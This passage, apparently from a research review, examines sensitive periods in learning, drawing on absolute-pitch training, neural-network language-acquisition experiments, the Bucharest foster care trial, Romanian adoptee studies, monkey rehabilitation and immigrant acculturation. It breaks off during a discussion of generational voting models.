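The sensitive period for absolute pitch may not fully close. In *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) trained 12 adult musicians without drugs for an average of 21 hours over eight weeks. Their average accuracy at naming all twelve notes rose from 14% to 32%. Two reached 89% and 78%, and one of those two had not started learning music until age 24.

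These learners were unusually committed. Of the 48 people who began, most dropped out or trained too little to take the final test, and the two most successful already scored 36% before training. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with a strict critical period, and Wong and colleagues argue that the evidence fits a sensitive period better. If they are right, valproate may have sped up a kind of learning that some adults can manage without the drug.

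### Why earlier learning could slow later change

Earlier learning can make a learner less responsive to new evidence without any physical brake. Suppose a child estimates how often a neighbour's dog is friendly by averaging all their meetings. After *n* meetings, the next one changes the estimate as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + (new observation − old estimate) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Suppose two children each estimate how likely a dog is to be friendly from the share of their past meetings with it that were friendly. If the dog was friendly in 8 of the first child's 10 meetings, the estimate is 80%, and one unfriendly meeting lowers it to 72.7%. If the dog was friendly in 800 of the second child's 1,000 meetings, the estimate is also 80%, but one unfriendly meeting lowers it only to 79.9%. The same observation has about 91 times as much effect on the less experienced child's estimate. It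 would take 6 unfriendly meetings in a row to lower the first child's estimate to 50%, and 600 to lower the second's as far.

The experienced child has not lost any ability to learn, and would form an opinion of a new dog as quickly as anyone else. The child is right to change their opinion of a familiar dog slowly if its character is stable, but the old meetings should count for less if the dog has changed, perhaps because of an injury. Someone who moves to a country with a different language has a similar reason to give new experience more weight.

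Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin describe computer models that treat a sensitive period as learning of this general kind, in which experience gradually refines the brain's expectations. They also mention simulations by Frankenhuis and Walasek (2020) of the evolutionary pressures on sensitive periods. Evolution could help reconcile the two accounts. If young animals normally gather evidence at a predictable pace, a brain that becomes less plastic at a set age will behave much like one that becomes less plastic as it gathers evidence. The two would differ mainly when experience is missing or unusual, as with the kittens raised in darkness.

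In the formula, the child corrects a smaller share of the error with every meeting, but a network trained at a constant learning rate has no such rule. If the child always corrected 5% of the error, 10 unfriendly meetings would lower an estimate of 80% to about 48%, however many meetings had come before. Experience alone therefore need not make a network respond less to new evidence, although engineers can produce a similar effect by lowering the learning rate.

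Earlier learning can also resist change because later learning depends on it. Knudsen describes sensitive periods as ending first in circuits that do basic processing and later in circuits that build on them. For example, the periods for combining the images from the two eyes end long before those for recognising complex objects. Changing a basic circuit late could disrupt everything that relies on it. Under this mechanism, called entrenchment, the basic parts of a system should be harder to change than the more advanced ones.

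A learner can sometimes work around a basic circuit that developed abnormally. Children born deaf miss early experience that the hearing areas of the cortex need. Some later receive cochlear implants, which send signals to the auditory nerve. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin report that these children's later progress in speech depends most on brain regions that deafness had not affected. They suggest that regions whose sensitive periods are still open take over some of the processing.

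### Age and language learning in people

Language is a useful test of the two accounts because people start learning languages at different ages, and some stop using their first one. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), Koga, Kando and Miyao summarise the evidence that starting age matters. People who start a second language early are more likely to have a native accent. Among Korean and Chinese immigrants to the United States, those who arrived later were worse at judging whether English sentences were grammatical. A large study with participants from around the world also found that grammar is harder to learn later.

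These studies cannot easily separate age from earlier learning. Someone who starts English at 30 has an older brain than someone who starts at 5, but also 25 more years of practice in another language. The kitten reversal experiments had a similar problem.

Deaf people who first encounter sign language late are a better comparison, since many have had little access to any earlier language. Koga and colleagues describe research in which these late learners did worse on a test of word structure in American Sign Language than people who had learned it from birth or early childhood. Interference from a well-learned first language is unlikely to explain this, so the result favours the maturational account. It isn't conclusive, because growing up with little language may affect development in other ways. Knudsen also notes that a circuit without normal input can settle into an abnormal pattern,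 which may be hard to change.

International adoptees lose one language early and replace it with another. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of adoptees who have no conscious memory of their birth language. Koreans adopted in Sweden and the Netherlands learned to tell Korean speech sounds apart faster than people who had never been exposed to Korean. In people adopted from China into French-speaking families, the brain's response to Chinese sounds was closer to that of Chinese speakers than to that of people who knew only French.

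The advantage did not extend to Korean grammar, on which the Korean adoptees in Sweden did worse than Swedish speakers who had not been adopted. According to Koga and colleagues, Koreans adopted by French families before the age of ten also failed to recognise Korean words and sentences in tests. Adoptees can therefore lose the ability to use a language but keep a trace that helps them relearn its sounds.

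### Do networks find a second language harder if they start late?

Neural networks do not age biologically, so researchers can use them to study the effects of earlier learning separately. If earlier learning alone produces the human pattern, a network that trains longer on one language should learn a second one less easily and be less likely to forget the first when training on it stops.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating critical period effects in language acquisition through neural language models*. As Koga and colleagues describe their results, text models with standard training showed neither effect. Constantinescu and colleagues also used a method called elastic weight consolidation to imitate a fall in plasticity. After the first language, it adds a penalty to the loss:

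total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of *F* × (current weight − weight after the first language)²

Here *F* is the Fisher information for each weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest for changes to the weights that matter most for the first language. It is the network's equivalent of a biological brake, and researchers have to add it.

Koga and colleagues looked for the same effects in speech. They trained HuBERT, a network that learns from recordings without transcripts, on recordings of adults talking to young children. The networks trained on Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 updates, then on English for another 120,000. To test each network, the researchers played it two similar sounds, such as "dig" and "dog", followed by one of them in another speaker's voice, and checked which of the first two it represented as more similar to the third.

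Networks that started English later generally did as well as those that started earlier, or better. When English came first, the networks with the most English training tended to lose more of their ability to distinguish English sounds after switching to another language. Humans show the opposite pattern in both cases.

Even the networks that switched from Japanese or French to English earliest did worse than those trained only on English. However, the shortfall was largest after a short period of training on the first language, whereas entrenchment should increase with more training. The comparison is also imperfect because the English-only networks went through two rounds of training and the others went through three.

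A smaller study, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026), examined changes inside a two-layer text model as it moved from English to German or Finnish. Elastic weight consolidation reduced changes to the weights most important for English by about 6%, but made almost no difference to how the two layers represented English sentences. Benymon and colleagues ran each condition only once, with 20 test sentences per language. They always introduced the second language at the same point, so the study does not test whether starting later makes that language harder to learn.

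### Traces of a forgotten language in a network

Plantinga and colleagues asked whether a network would keep traces of a forgotten language, as adoptees do. They used networks with about 109 million weights that turn recorded speech into text. In each network, a 12-layer encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the words. They trained "adoptee" networks on German, French or English, then switched them abruptly to another of the three, with about 1,000 hours of recordings available in each language.

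Most of the networks switched after 8,400 updates. By then they had basic proficiency but still got 14% of words wrong in German, 28% in English and 34% in French. The researchers did not lower the learning rate later in training, so a falling rate cannot explain any trace of the first language. The rate rose steadily over a warm-up of 12,000 updates, so these networks never trained on their first language at the full rate.

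A network that switched from German to French soon lost its ability to process German. To measure the loss, the researchers connected its encoder, as it trained on French, to a decoder that had been trained on German. After 4,000 updates on French, the pair predicted the next piece of German text correctly 25.9% of the time. It scored 25.4% when the researchers shuffled the sound information, so it was using almost nothing from the recordings. The network learned French quickly and finished with an accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

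The researchers found traces of German in two ways. In the first, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier to identify German speech sounds from the output of each layer. In layers 1 to 4, the classifier worked better than one trained on the French-only network. The advantage was smaller in layers 5 to 8 and disappeared in layers 9 to 12.

They also compared which of 500 German recordings each network represented as similar, layer by layer. In layers 1 to 4, the adoptee network still resembled German-trained networks more than a French-only network did. This difference levelled off at 8.3% on the researchers' scale (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 13.7%) and did not fade with further French training. The later layers showed almost no trace of the early German training.

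Part of this trace may not have been specific to German. A network that switched from English to French, and was never trained on German, showed a 6.3% difference in the same comparison. English and German are related, so early training on either may produce features useful for both.

The relearning test better distinguishes the effect of early exposure to German from that of early exposure to English. Plantinga and colleagues trained all three networks on German and counted the updates needed to reach 70% accuracy. The German-to-French network needed 14.3% fewer than the French-only network and 12.8% fewer than the English-to-French network, so most of its advantage came from early exposure to German specifically.

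To locate the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of encoder layers between the adoptee and French-only networks. They briefly retrained the connections between the old and new layers, then taught both networks German. The gap in learning speed was smallest when they exchanged layers 1 to 4. They say in the abstract that the advantage "disappeared", but elsewhere they say only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it. The safer conclusion is that much of the advantage was in the early layers.

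Plantinga and colleagues attribute the trace to entrenchment. In their view, changing the early layers would disrupt the later ones that depend on them, so the network keeps and reuses its early features. A simpler possible explanation is that the early layers, which detect basic properties of sound, already work well enough for French after training on German, so further training changes them little. Switching between less similar languages would help distinguish these explanations.

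The experiment also does not show that *early* exposure is special, because the researchers varied how long the first language lasted but did not introduce it later in training. A network that learned French first, then spent 8,400 updates on German before returning to French, might keep just as strong a trace of German. Longer exposure did not always leave a stronger trace, which on average was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and slightly weaker after 8,400.

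### What can networks show about the brain?

If an effect appears in a neural network that does not mature, the effect does not require maturation. Plantinga and colleagues found faster relearning in such networks, so the same effect in adoptees is not, by itself, evidence of a biological window. They also argue that learning should be the default explanation for critical-period effects, and that anyone who proposes a maturational cause must show what it explains that learning does not.

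That is a reasonable standard for traces of a forgotten language. It is less convincing for the difficulty of learning a second language late, because networks with standard training have not reproduced that difficulty. Early experience left a trace in the adoptee networks but caused practically no lasting harm. They learned French almost perfectly and reached 80% accuracy with 30% fewer updates than a network starting from scratch.

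Koga and colleagues consider their results consistent with an innate biological mechanism. But a network's failure to show an effect is weak evidence about the brain, because networks forget so readily. Adults usually keep their first language when they learn another, whereas these networks overwrote much of theirs, which makes them a poor test of whether old learning can interfere with new learning. A network that retained its first language as well as people do might also have more difficulty learning a second.

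Experiments on brains provide more direct evidence. Removing perineuronal nets makes the adult visual cortex more plastic without first erasing what the animal has learned, which is hard to explain if earlier learning is the only obstacle. But experience can change when a period ends, as the delayed eye-opening experiments show. Maturation and learning probably both contribute, in proportions that vary between systems. In an artificial network, the closest equivalents of the biological brakes are a falling learning rate and penalties on changing important weights, and engineers can remove either.

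## What does early social deprivation leave behind in children?

Children who spend their first months or years in poor-quality institutions often develop difficulties with learning, attention and relationships. Some of these difficulties fade after the children move to good homes, but others last into adulthood. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of foster care in Bucharest and a long follow-up of Romanian children adopted into British families. Both studies mainly measured abilities and symptoms. They also recorded how the children behaved towards caregivers and strangers, but they did not test what the children came to value.

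### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 and is still the only randomised trial to compare foster care with institutional care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines nearly 20 years of its results. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes. The remaining 136 were aged 6 to 31 months, and their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that these institutions had about twelve children to each caregiver.

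The researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half the children to foster care and half to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had very little foster care at the time, so the team recruited 56 families for the 68 children assigned to it. Social workers supported the foster parents and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child. The children joined their new families at about 23 months old on average, with ages ranging from nearly 7 months to 33 months.

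The Romanian authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the researchers kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study. As family care expanded in Romania, most of the usual-care group also left the institutions, and all but 13 had moved to a family by age 18. At the last assessment, 37 of 65 foster children were no longer with their original foster family.

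The researchers still compared the children by their original assignment, because comparing them by where they ended up would have undone the randomisation. The trial therefore measures the effect of placing a child in a good foster home by about age two, compared with leaving the child in the institution, often to move to a family later. It probably underestimates the harm of spending a whole childhood in an institution.

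### What did foster care change?

The team assessed the children at 30, 42 and 54 months, then at 8, 12 and 16 to 18 years. These were the average benefits of foster care across all the assessments, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between children:

| Outcome | Benefit of foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from caregivers | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
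| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Indiscriminate friendliness | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety and low mood | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Brain electrical activity | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| Inattention and hyperactivity | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

A gain of 0.39 standard deviations is about 6 points on an ordinary IQ scale. This is notable because the programme aimed to improve relationships, not intelligence. The gain showed no clear sign of fading by late adolescence. Foster care had practically no effect on inattention and hyperactivity. It also had almost no effect on aggression and rule-breaking in early childhood, but reduced them by adolescence.

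The two largest effects on psychiatric symptoms were on social withdrawal and indiscriminate friendliness, both specifically linked to a lack of early care. A withdrawn child rarely seeks comfort from a caregiver, even when upset. Psychiatrists call a severe form of this withdrawal reactive attachment disorder. An indiscriminately friendly child approaches strangers with little caution and may wander off with one, a pattern called disinhibited social engagement disorder.

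Both problems concern how a child treats other people, so they are closer to values than IQ is. But a child may hug a stranger because they cannot recognise social boundaries or have never had a familiar adult to prefer, rather than because they prefer strangers to familiar people. Ratings of friendliness cannot distinguish these explanations.

Withdrawal seems easier to correct than indiscriminate friendliness. According to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, withdrawn behaviour in the Bucharest trial decreased when care improved, while indiscriminate friendliness decreased more slowly. Some other studies found that indiscriminate friendliness persisted after children joined foster or adoptive families, though a more recent one found that both problems tended to decline. The Bucharest ratings came from caregivers, and foster parents may describe a child more favourably than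 institution staff would.

At 42 months, the team observed attachment more directly using the Strange Situation, a standard procedure in which a caregiver briefly leaves the child and then returns. A securely attached child typically seeks comfort from the caregiver and then goes back to playing. Children assigned to foster care were more often securely attached than those assigned to usual care.

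Foster care also affected the body's response to stress. In a study Katie McLaughlin and colleagues published in 2015, the children did mildly stressful tasks at about age 12. Those assigned to usual care had a blunted response, including a smaller rise in cortisol, a hormone that helps the body cope with stress. The foster care group responded much like children who had always lived with their families.

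Foster care improved the children's practical skills, but at nearly 19 they were still well behind children who had never lived in an institution. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, describes a follow-up of 93 of the original participants. In skills such as communication and looking after themselves, the usual-care group performed like average 12-and-a-half-year-olds and the foster care group like average 15-year-olds. The difference between the two groups may not be due to early experience alone, because the quality of care they received at 12 and 16 partly explained it.

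Another recent follow-up found a possible drawback of foster care. In *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, participants assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists at about age 22 than those assigned to usual care. Rapid catch-up growth after early deprivation may have contributed.

### How much did age at placement matter?

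Several analyses of the trial suggest that foster care worked best when it began before a certain age. Children placed before 24 months were more likely to become securely attached. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin interpret this kind of evidence as a sign of a sensitive period for attachment in the first two years. For the stress response, *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* tentatively puts the end of the sensitive period between 18 months and 2 years. At age 12, 79% of the children placed before 20 months were functioning well across several areas of life, compared with 46% of those placed later.

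These cut-offs are uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned which children went into foster care, but not the age at which they entered it, so the comparison of early and late placements is only correlational. It also covers fewer than 70 children. Splitting such a small group at 20 or 24 months cannot show whether the chances of recovery drop suddenly at that age or decline gradually.

The combined analysis treated age at placement as a continuous variable. Earlier placement was associated with higher IQ and more mature brain activity, but not clearly with physical size. The advantage shrank as the children grew up. For IQ, growth and brain activity together, the standardised association with age at placement was 0.23 at 42 months, 0.18 at 8 years and 0.09 at 16 years, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. For psychiatric symptoms, the advantage of earlier placement was no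 longer detectable by age 8.

A strict critical period should leave a lasting difference between children placed before it ended and those placed after. The differences faded, which fits a sensitive period better, at least for children placed between 7 and 33 months. This does not show that children can wait longer for a family without harm, because every child in the foster group joined one before age three.

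Stability became more important with age. Adolescents still living with their original foster family had fewer psychiatric symptoms than those who had moved, and did better on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. The two groups had been similar at the start of the trial, so it is less likely that only the easier children kept their placements. But difficulties that developed later could have caused some of the moves.

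### The English and Romanian adoptees

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell in December 1989, British families adopted many children from Romanian institutions. According to *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, the children in these institutions were often malnourished, spent much of their time confined to cots, and had few toys and minimal contact with other people.

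Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, followed 165 of the Romanian adoptees until they were 22 to 25, along with a comparison group of 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation. The Romanian children had arrived in Britain aged between 2 weeks and 43 months. The researchers assessed both groups at ages 6, 11 and 15 and again in young adulthood.

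The study mainly compared 67 children who had spent less than six months in an institution with 98 who had spent longer. At most ages, the first group had about as few symptoms as the British adoptees. The second group had high rates of autistic features, indiscriminate friendliness, and inattention and overactivity. These difficulties were present by age 6 and continued into adulthood, even though the adoptive families were generally stable and supportive.

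By contrast, cognitive impairment, defined as an IQ below 80, was much more common in the long-deprived group than among the British adoptees at ages 6 and 11, but the rates were about the same by young adulthood. This is good evidence that some effects of severe deprivation can fade over many years. It does not show that the group's average IQ had fully recovered, because the measure is only the share of people below 80. The adult assessment also used a shorter test, and about a quarter of the long-deprived group did not take part.

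Emotional problems appeared late. The groups were practically identical at age 6, but by young adulthood, anxiety and low mood were three to four times as common in the long-deprived group. Early assessments can evidently miss some of a deficit's effects. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces much of this late increase to unemployment and poor friendships, which followed from the earlier difficulties. If that is right, the early problems could have caused the distress by making adult life harder, even if deprivation did not directly damage the brain's control of mood.

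Outcomes also varied widely between individuals. Of the 72 long-deprived adoptees who took part as young adults, 15 (21%) had never met the study's threshold for any of the problems. Another 18 (25%) had met the threshold for at least one problem at every assessment. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suggest that genetic differences may help explain why some children were more resilient, but the evidence was preliminary.

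### Is six months a real threshold?

The researchers chose six months because earlier analyses had found a sudden increase in risk among children who spent between 6 and 12 months in institutions. The adult results are less clear-cut:

| Outcome in young adulthood | British adoptees | Under 6 months | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14.3% | 10.0% | 36.1% |
| No qualifications beyond school exams at 16 | 19.0% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
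| Used mental health services at 15 to 23 | 9.5% | 22.9% | 43.1% |

Unemployment fits a threshold well, but the other two outcomes look more like a gradual increase. The groups were small, so the differences between the British adoptees and the briefly deprived group could be due to chance. The under-six-months group is also imperfect evidence that a short stay is harmless, because 21 of its 67 members had come directly from their own homes and had never lived in an institution.

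Good care can still help after six months of age, because the children in the Bucharest foster care group benefited even though all of them were older than that when they joined a family. In studies of other adoptees, the increase in risk often begins at a later adoption age when the institution was less depriving, so the threshold probably depends on the severity of the deprivation as well as on the child's age.

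### What can each study establish?

Because the Bucharest trial was randomised, the differences between its two groups are good evidence that assignment to foster care caused the benefits. Without randomisation, healthier or more appealing children might have been more likely to join families, and their better outcomes might have had nothing to do with foster care.

The adoptee study did not randomly assign children to longer or shorter stays in institutions, but the timing of the government's fall partly made up for this. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that virtually no children left the institutions before the government fell, so how long a child stayed depended largely on when that child was born. Families therefore had little opportunity to adopt the healthiest children early and leave the others behind. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues also found no significant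 difference in birthweight between children who had spent more than six months in institutions and those who had spent less, and no difference in several genes linked to developmental problems.

Many children died in the institutions, by some estimates up to 40% each winter. Those who survived a long stay may have been unusually robust, so the study may underestimate the harm. However, the researchers knew little about conditions before birth, including whether the mothers had smoked or drunk heavily.

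The adoptee study is better suited than the Bucharest study to finding out what remains after care improves drastically. The adoptees moved from severe deprivation to well-resourced families, and only one adoption broke down. In the Bucharest study, many children in both groups moved more than once, and the groups' experiences became more alike over time.

Neither study can separate the age at which deprivation ended from its length. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* gives the adoptees' average age on entering an institution as 0.34 months, or about ten days. In the notation of the deficit-timing test, the start of the deficit (*s*) was close to zero for almost every child, so

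age at rescue = *s* + *d* ≈ *d*

where *d* is the length of the deprivation. As in the kitten reversal experiments, the worse outcomes after a later rescue could therefore reflect the end of a sensitive period, the accumulation of harm, or both.

A full deficit-timing test would compare children who spent equally long in institutions at different ages, such as from birth to 12 months and from 12 to 24 months. No one could ethically arrange this experiment. Nearly all the children in these two groups entered institutions soon after birth, so they do not provide a natural version of it either. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not examine sensitive periods in any detail.

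### Deprivation is different from abuse

Psychologists distinguish deprivation, the absence of experiences a child needs, from threat, which includes violence and other experiences of harm or danger. For example, a child whom nobody talks to lacks practice in conversation, while a child whose parent hits them may learn to expect danger from adults. This distinction is similar to the one between missing and wrong experience in the animal studies, although the same child can suffer both deprivation and threat.

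The Romanian studies are mainly about deprivation, but it is difficult to attribute any particular outcome to the absence of a responsive caregiver alone. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin note that losing parental care is itself highly stressful for a young child, and that stress can affect sensitive periods. The adoptees had also lacked adequate food and hygiene. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to abuse or other kinds of trauma.

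Children in the Romanian institutions had mostly missed out on care, which limits the comparison with a learner that has acquired bad values. Adoptees who replaced one language with another, by contrast, had learned something specific, which then competed with something new. The institutionalized children's persistent difficulties are evidence that early deprivation can have lasting effects, but they are little help in judging whether a child who learned cruelty or dishonesty could later unlearn it. Callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others, would be more relevant to that question than attention or IQ.

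### Can specialist help improve recovery?

In 2017, Sonuga-Barke and colleagues concluded that the lasting effects of early deprivation "seem insusceptible to years of nurturance and support" in adoptive families. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) followed the same adoptees and compared those who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 with those who had not. The analysis suggests that professional help might achieve more than a good home alone.

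Between age 11 and young adulthood, the adoptees who had received help improved more in autistic features, indiscriminate friendliness, inattention and overactivity, and IQ. In an analysis of both kinds of help together, therapy was more closely linked with improvement in friendliness and attention, and educational support with improvement in autistic features and IQ. Neither was linked with better mental health in adulthood.

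These results are encouraging but may exaggerate the benefits of help. Children with more severe problems were more likely to receive it, and they had more room to improve. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when tested again, even without treatment. The whole-group analysis adjusted for sex, age and length of deprivation, but not for the severity of these symptoms at age 11.

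Two other results suggest that this explains part of the association. Adoptees who were deprived for longer also improved more in autistic features, friendliness and IQ, although deprivation can hardly have helped them. Before adjustment, bullying and other bad childhood experiences were also linked with greater improvement in autistic features and attention. However, help was still linked with improvement within the group of adoptees with more autistic features. Severity varied within that group too, so settling the question would require a randomized trial.

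### Monkeys and their younger companions

An experiment on monkeys gives stronger evidence that recovery can depend on the right kind of experience. In the 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues raised rhesus monkeys in total isolation. After six months, the monkeys rocked, clutched themselves and withdrew from others. Early attempts to rehabilitate them failed, and normal monkeys of the same age often attacked them.

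In *Social Rehabilitation of Isolate-Reared Monkeys* (1972), Stephen Suomi and Harlow paired four males that had spent their first six months in isolation with gentler companions, normal females only three months old. At that age the females still clung to others, and they approached the males without aggression. As the females grew, they began to play, and the males gradually joined in. After 26 weeks, the males had recovered from almost all their abnormal behaviour.

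The sample was very small, and recovery in monkeys does not guarantee recovery in children. But the result matters because researchers had taken the earlier failures as evidence of a critical period for social behaviour. The isolated monkeys could still learn to interact with others if their companions did not frighten them. In 1975, Melinda Novak and Harlow reported a similar recovery in monkeys that had been isolated for a year.

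### Does puberty offer a second chance?

Puberty may be another chance to correct the effects of early deprivation, at least in the stress response. According to *Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development*, children adopted from institutions can have a blunted cortisol response for years after they move to supportive homes. Megan Gunnar proposed that puberty makes the stress response system more responsive to a child's current environment, so it could adjust if conditions have improved since infancy.

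In 2019, Gunnar and colleagues tested this by repeatedly measuring cortisol in adopted and non-adopted young people as they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of others. Before puberty, those adopted from institutions had a blunted cortisol response. As they went through puberty, their response increased until it resembled that of the non-adopted group. This is better evidence than comparing younger and older children, because the researchers followed the same individuals over time.

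*The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* describes animal studies in which plasticity increased with puberty rather than with age. This suggests that a biological change such as puberty may reopen a sensitive period, as some drugs appear to do in adult animals. Greater plasticity could also be a risk, since it would make a young person more susceptible to a harsh environment as well as a supportive one.

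The evidence for recalibration remains limited. *Assessing the stability of psychobiological stress reactivity during adolescence* finds some support for it in both cross-sectional and longitudinal studies, but mainly in young people who had lived in institutions. A 2017 paper by Kumsta, Schlotz and colleagues, listed by King's College London's *The English and Romanian Adoptee (ERA) project*, reports disrupted regulation of stress hormones in adult adoptees twenty years after severe deprivation. This fits poorly with complete recovery, since these adults had gone through puberty in much better surroundings. Both findings could be correct if puberty restores the response to a stressful event but not every other aspect of hormone regulation, or if it helps only some people.

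A more typical cortisol response does not necessarily mean better mental health. In the British study, the long-deprived adoptees' emotional problems increased most between age 15 and young adulthood, when most of them would have been through puberty.

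## Are human values themselves formed in a sensitive period?

Early deprivation can cause lasting difficulties with attention and relationships, but people with these difficulties may still care about the same things as everyone else, so whether values also become fixed early is a separate question. Research on it covers concern for others in children who lacked parental care, cultural identity in immigrants, party preference in voters, and changes in adults' attitudes over many years.

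If values form in a period that closes at a certain age, later experience has no lasting effect on them. If openness only declines, the same experience has a smaller lasting effect on an older person than on a younger one. A third possibility is that values change slowly, at much the same rate at every age. Stable values in adults do not show which of these is right, because adults who could still change may have no reason to while their surroundings stay the same.

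### Concern for others after early deprivation

Callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and a weak response to other people's distress, affect how much a person cares about others' suffering. Early care could plausibly influence these traits. In *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018) propose that children whose own distress gets a sensitive response may become better at responding to distress in others.

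*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of research on people who have lived in institutions or foster homes, reports that they have more callous and unemotional traits on average than the general population. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to their care, because the studies had no measurements from before the children entered it. A child who already seems cold may be harder to look after, which could lead to worse or less stable care. Most of the studies also did not separate callousness from aggression and other behavioural problems.

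The Bucharest trial avoids the first difficulty because it assigned children to foster care at random. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that boys assigned to foster care later had fewer callous-unemotional traits than boys assigned to usual care, but found no such benefit in girls. The benefit in boys seemed to depend on how well caregivers responded to distress. The result needs replication because the trial was small and the benefit appeared in only one sex. The reduction in boys' callous-unemotional traits may also be part of a broader emotional improvement, since *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports less irritability at age 16 among those assigned to foster care.

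If the result is right, early care can affect concern for others many years later. However, the result does not show that care can ever come too late to have this effect, because every child in the foster group joined a family before the age of three. To test that, researchers would need to compare them with children who first received responsive care at, say, eight or twelve.

### Moving to a new culture

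Immigration changes people's surroundings abruptly and at different ages. In *A Sensitive Period for the Incorporation of a Cultural Meaning System* (1992), Minoura studied Japanese children growing up in the United States. Those who arrived before age 15 found American experiences more natural than those who arrived later did.

Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, point out a problem with this comparison. Minoura's participants were all of high-school age, and

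age at interview = age at arrival + years in the new country

A 17-year-old who arrived in the United States at 7 has lived there for ten years, while one who arrived at 15 has lived there for two. The early arrivals may have felt more at home simply because they had been there longer.

To separate the two, Cheung and colleagues surveyed 232 immigrants from Hong Kong to Vancouver. The participants were 18 to 60 years old, had arrived at ages 1 to 50, and had spent 2 to 39 years in Canada. They rated how strongly they identified with each culture, for instance by saying whether they enjoyed typical North American humour.

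Identification with Canada rose more with time there among people who had arrived young. The estimates imply that, among people who arrived at age 5, an extra ten years in Canada went with a score roughly half a point higher on a nine-point scale. Among those who arrived at 20, the difference was less than a tenth of a point. The rise was significant only among people who had arrived before about age 14 and a half.

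Fourteen and a half is the age at which the benefit of each year in Canada became too small to distinguish from zero in this sample, and a larger sample would probably have put it later. It doesn't show that a sensitive period ended then, because the statistical model assumed that the benefit shrinks steadily with age at arrival and so could not have detected a sudden stop. *US Immigrants’ Patterns of Acculturation are Sensitive to Their Age* (Chudek, 2015) reports that acculturation in the United States was related to age, language and cultural contact, but finds no evidence of a sensitive window in a larger sample of 569 people.

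People who have lived in a country for the same length of time can also differ in their exposure to its culture. Cheung and colleagues note that a child who arrives at 6 goes to a Canadian school and may join sports teams, unlike someone who arrives at 40. The two may also have come from families with different incomes or reasons for leaving Hong Kong. Unlike most adults, young children emigrate because their parents decide to.

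Identification with Chinese culture did not depend on age at arrival or on time in Canada. Immigrants who came to identify with Canada therefore seem to have added a second identity without weakening the first, although Vancouver's large Chinese community may have helped them maintain their Chinese identity. If values work the same way, acquiring new ones does not necessarily remove the old. But cultural identity is only a rough guide to values, since someone can enjoy Canadian jokes and still share their parents' priorities about family or money.

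### Political events in youth

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, political attitudes are easy to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become resistant to change. A rival hypothesis is that this resistance increases gradually throughout life. In 1989, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin tested both using repeated interviews with American voters, and their results favoured the impressionable-years hypothesis.

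*Opening "Openness to Change"* found that young adults were more sensitive than older adults to the Watergate scandal, which voters of all ages experienced at the same time. Studying a shared event helps address the possibility that young adults change their attitudes more often only because their lives change more, as they leave home, start work and make new friends. The finding is good evidence that age affects how people respond to the same event, but it concerns only one scandal in one country.

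Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021) examined the effects of many events across voters' lives in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*. They first had to separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. In the elections from 2000 to 2016, white Americans' voting preferences had no consistent relationship with age. When they arranged the same data by year of birth, the patterns from different elections nearly matched.

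They then treated each voter's party preference as partly a running total of past political events:

lasting impression = sum over all ages of (weight for that age × approval score that year)

The approval score is the president's approval rating minus 50, with the sign reversed for Democrats, so a positive score favours the Republicans. For someone born in 1959, the Republican Eisenhower's 71% approval in 1960 counts as +21 at age 1, and the Democrat Kennedy's 88% in 1961 counts as −38 at age 2. Ghitza and colleagues estimated the weights, along with other influences on voting, from 215,693 survey responses between 1960 and 2016.

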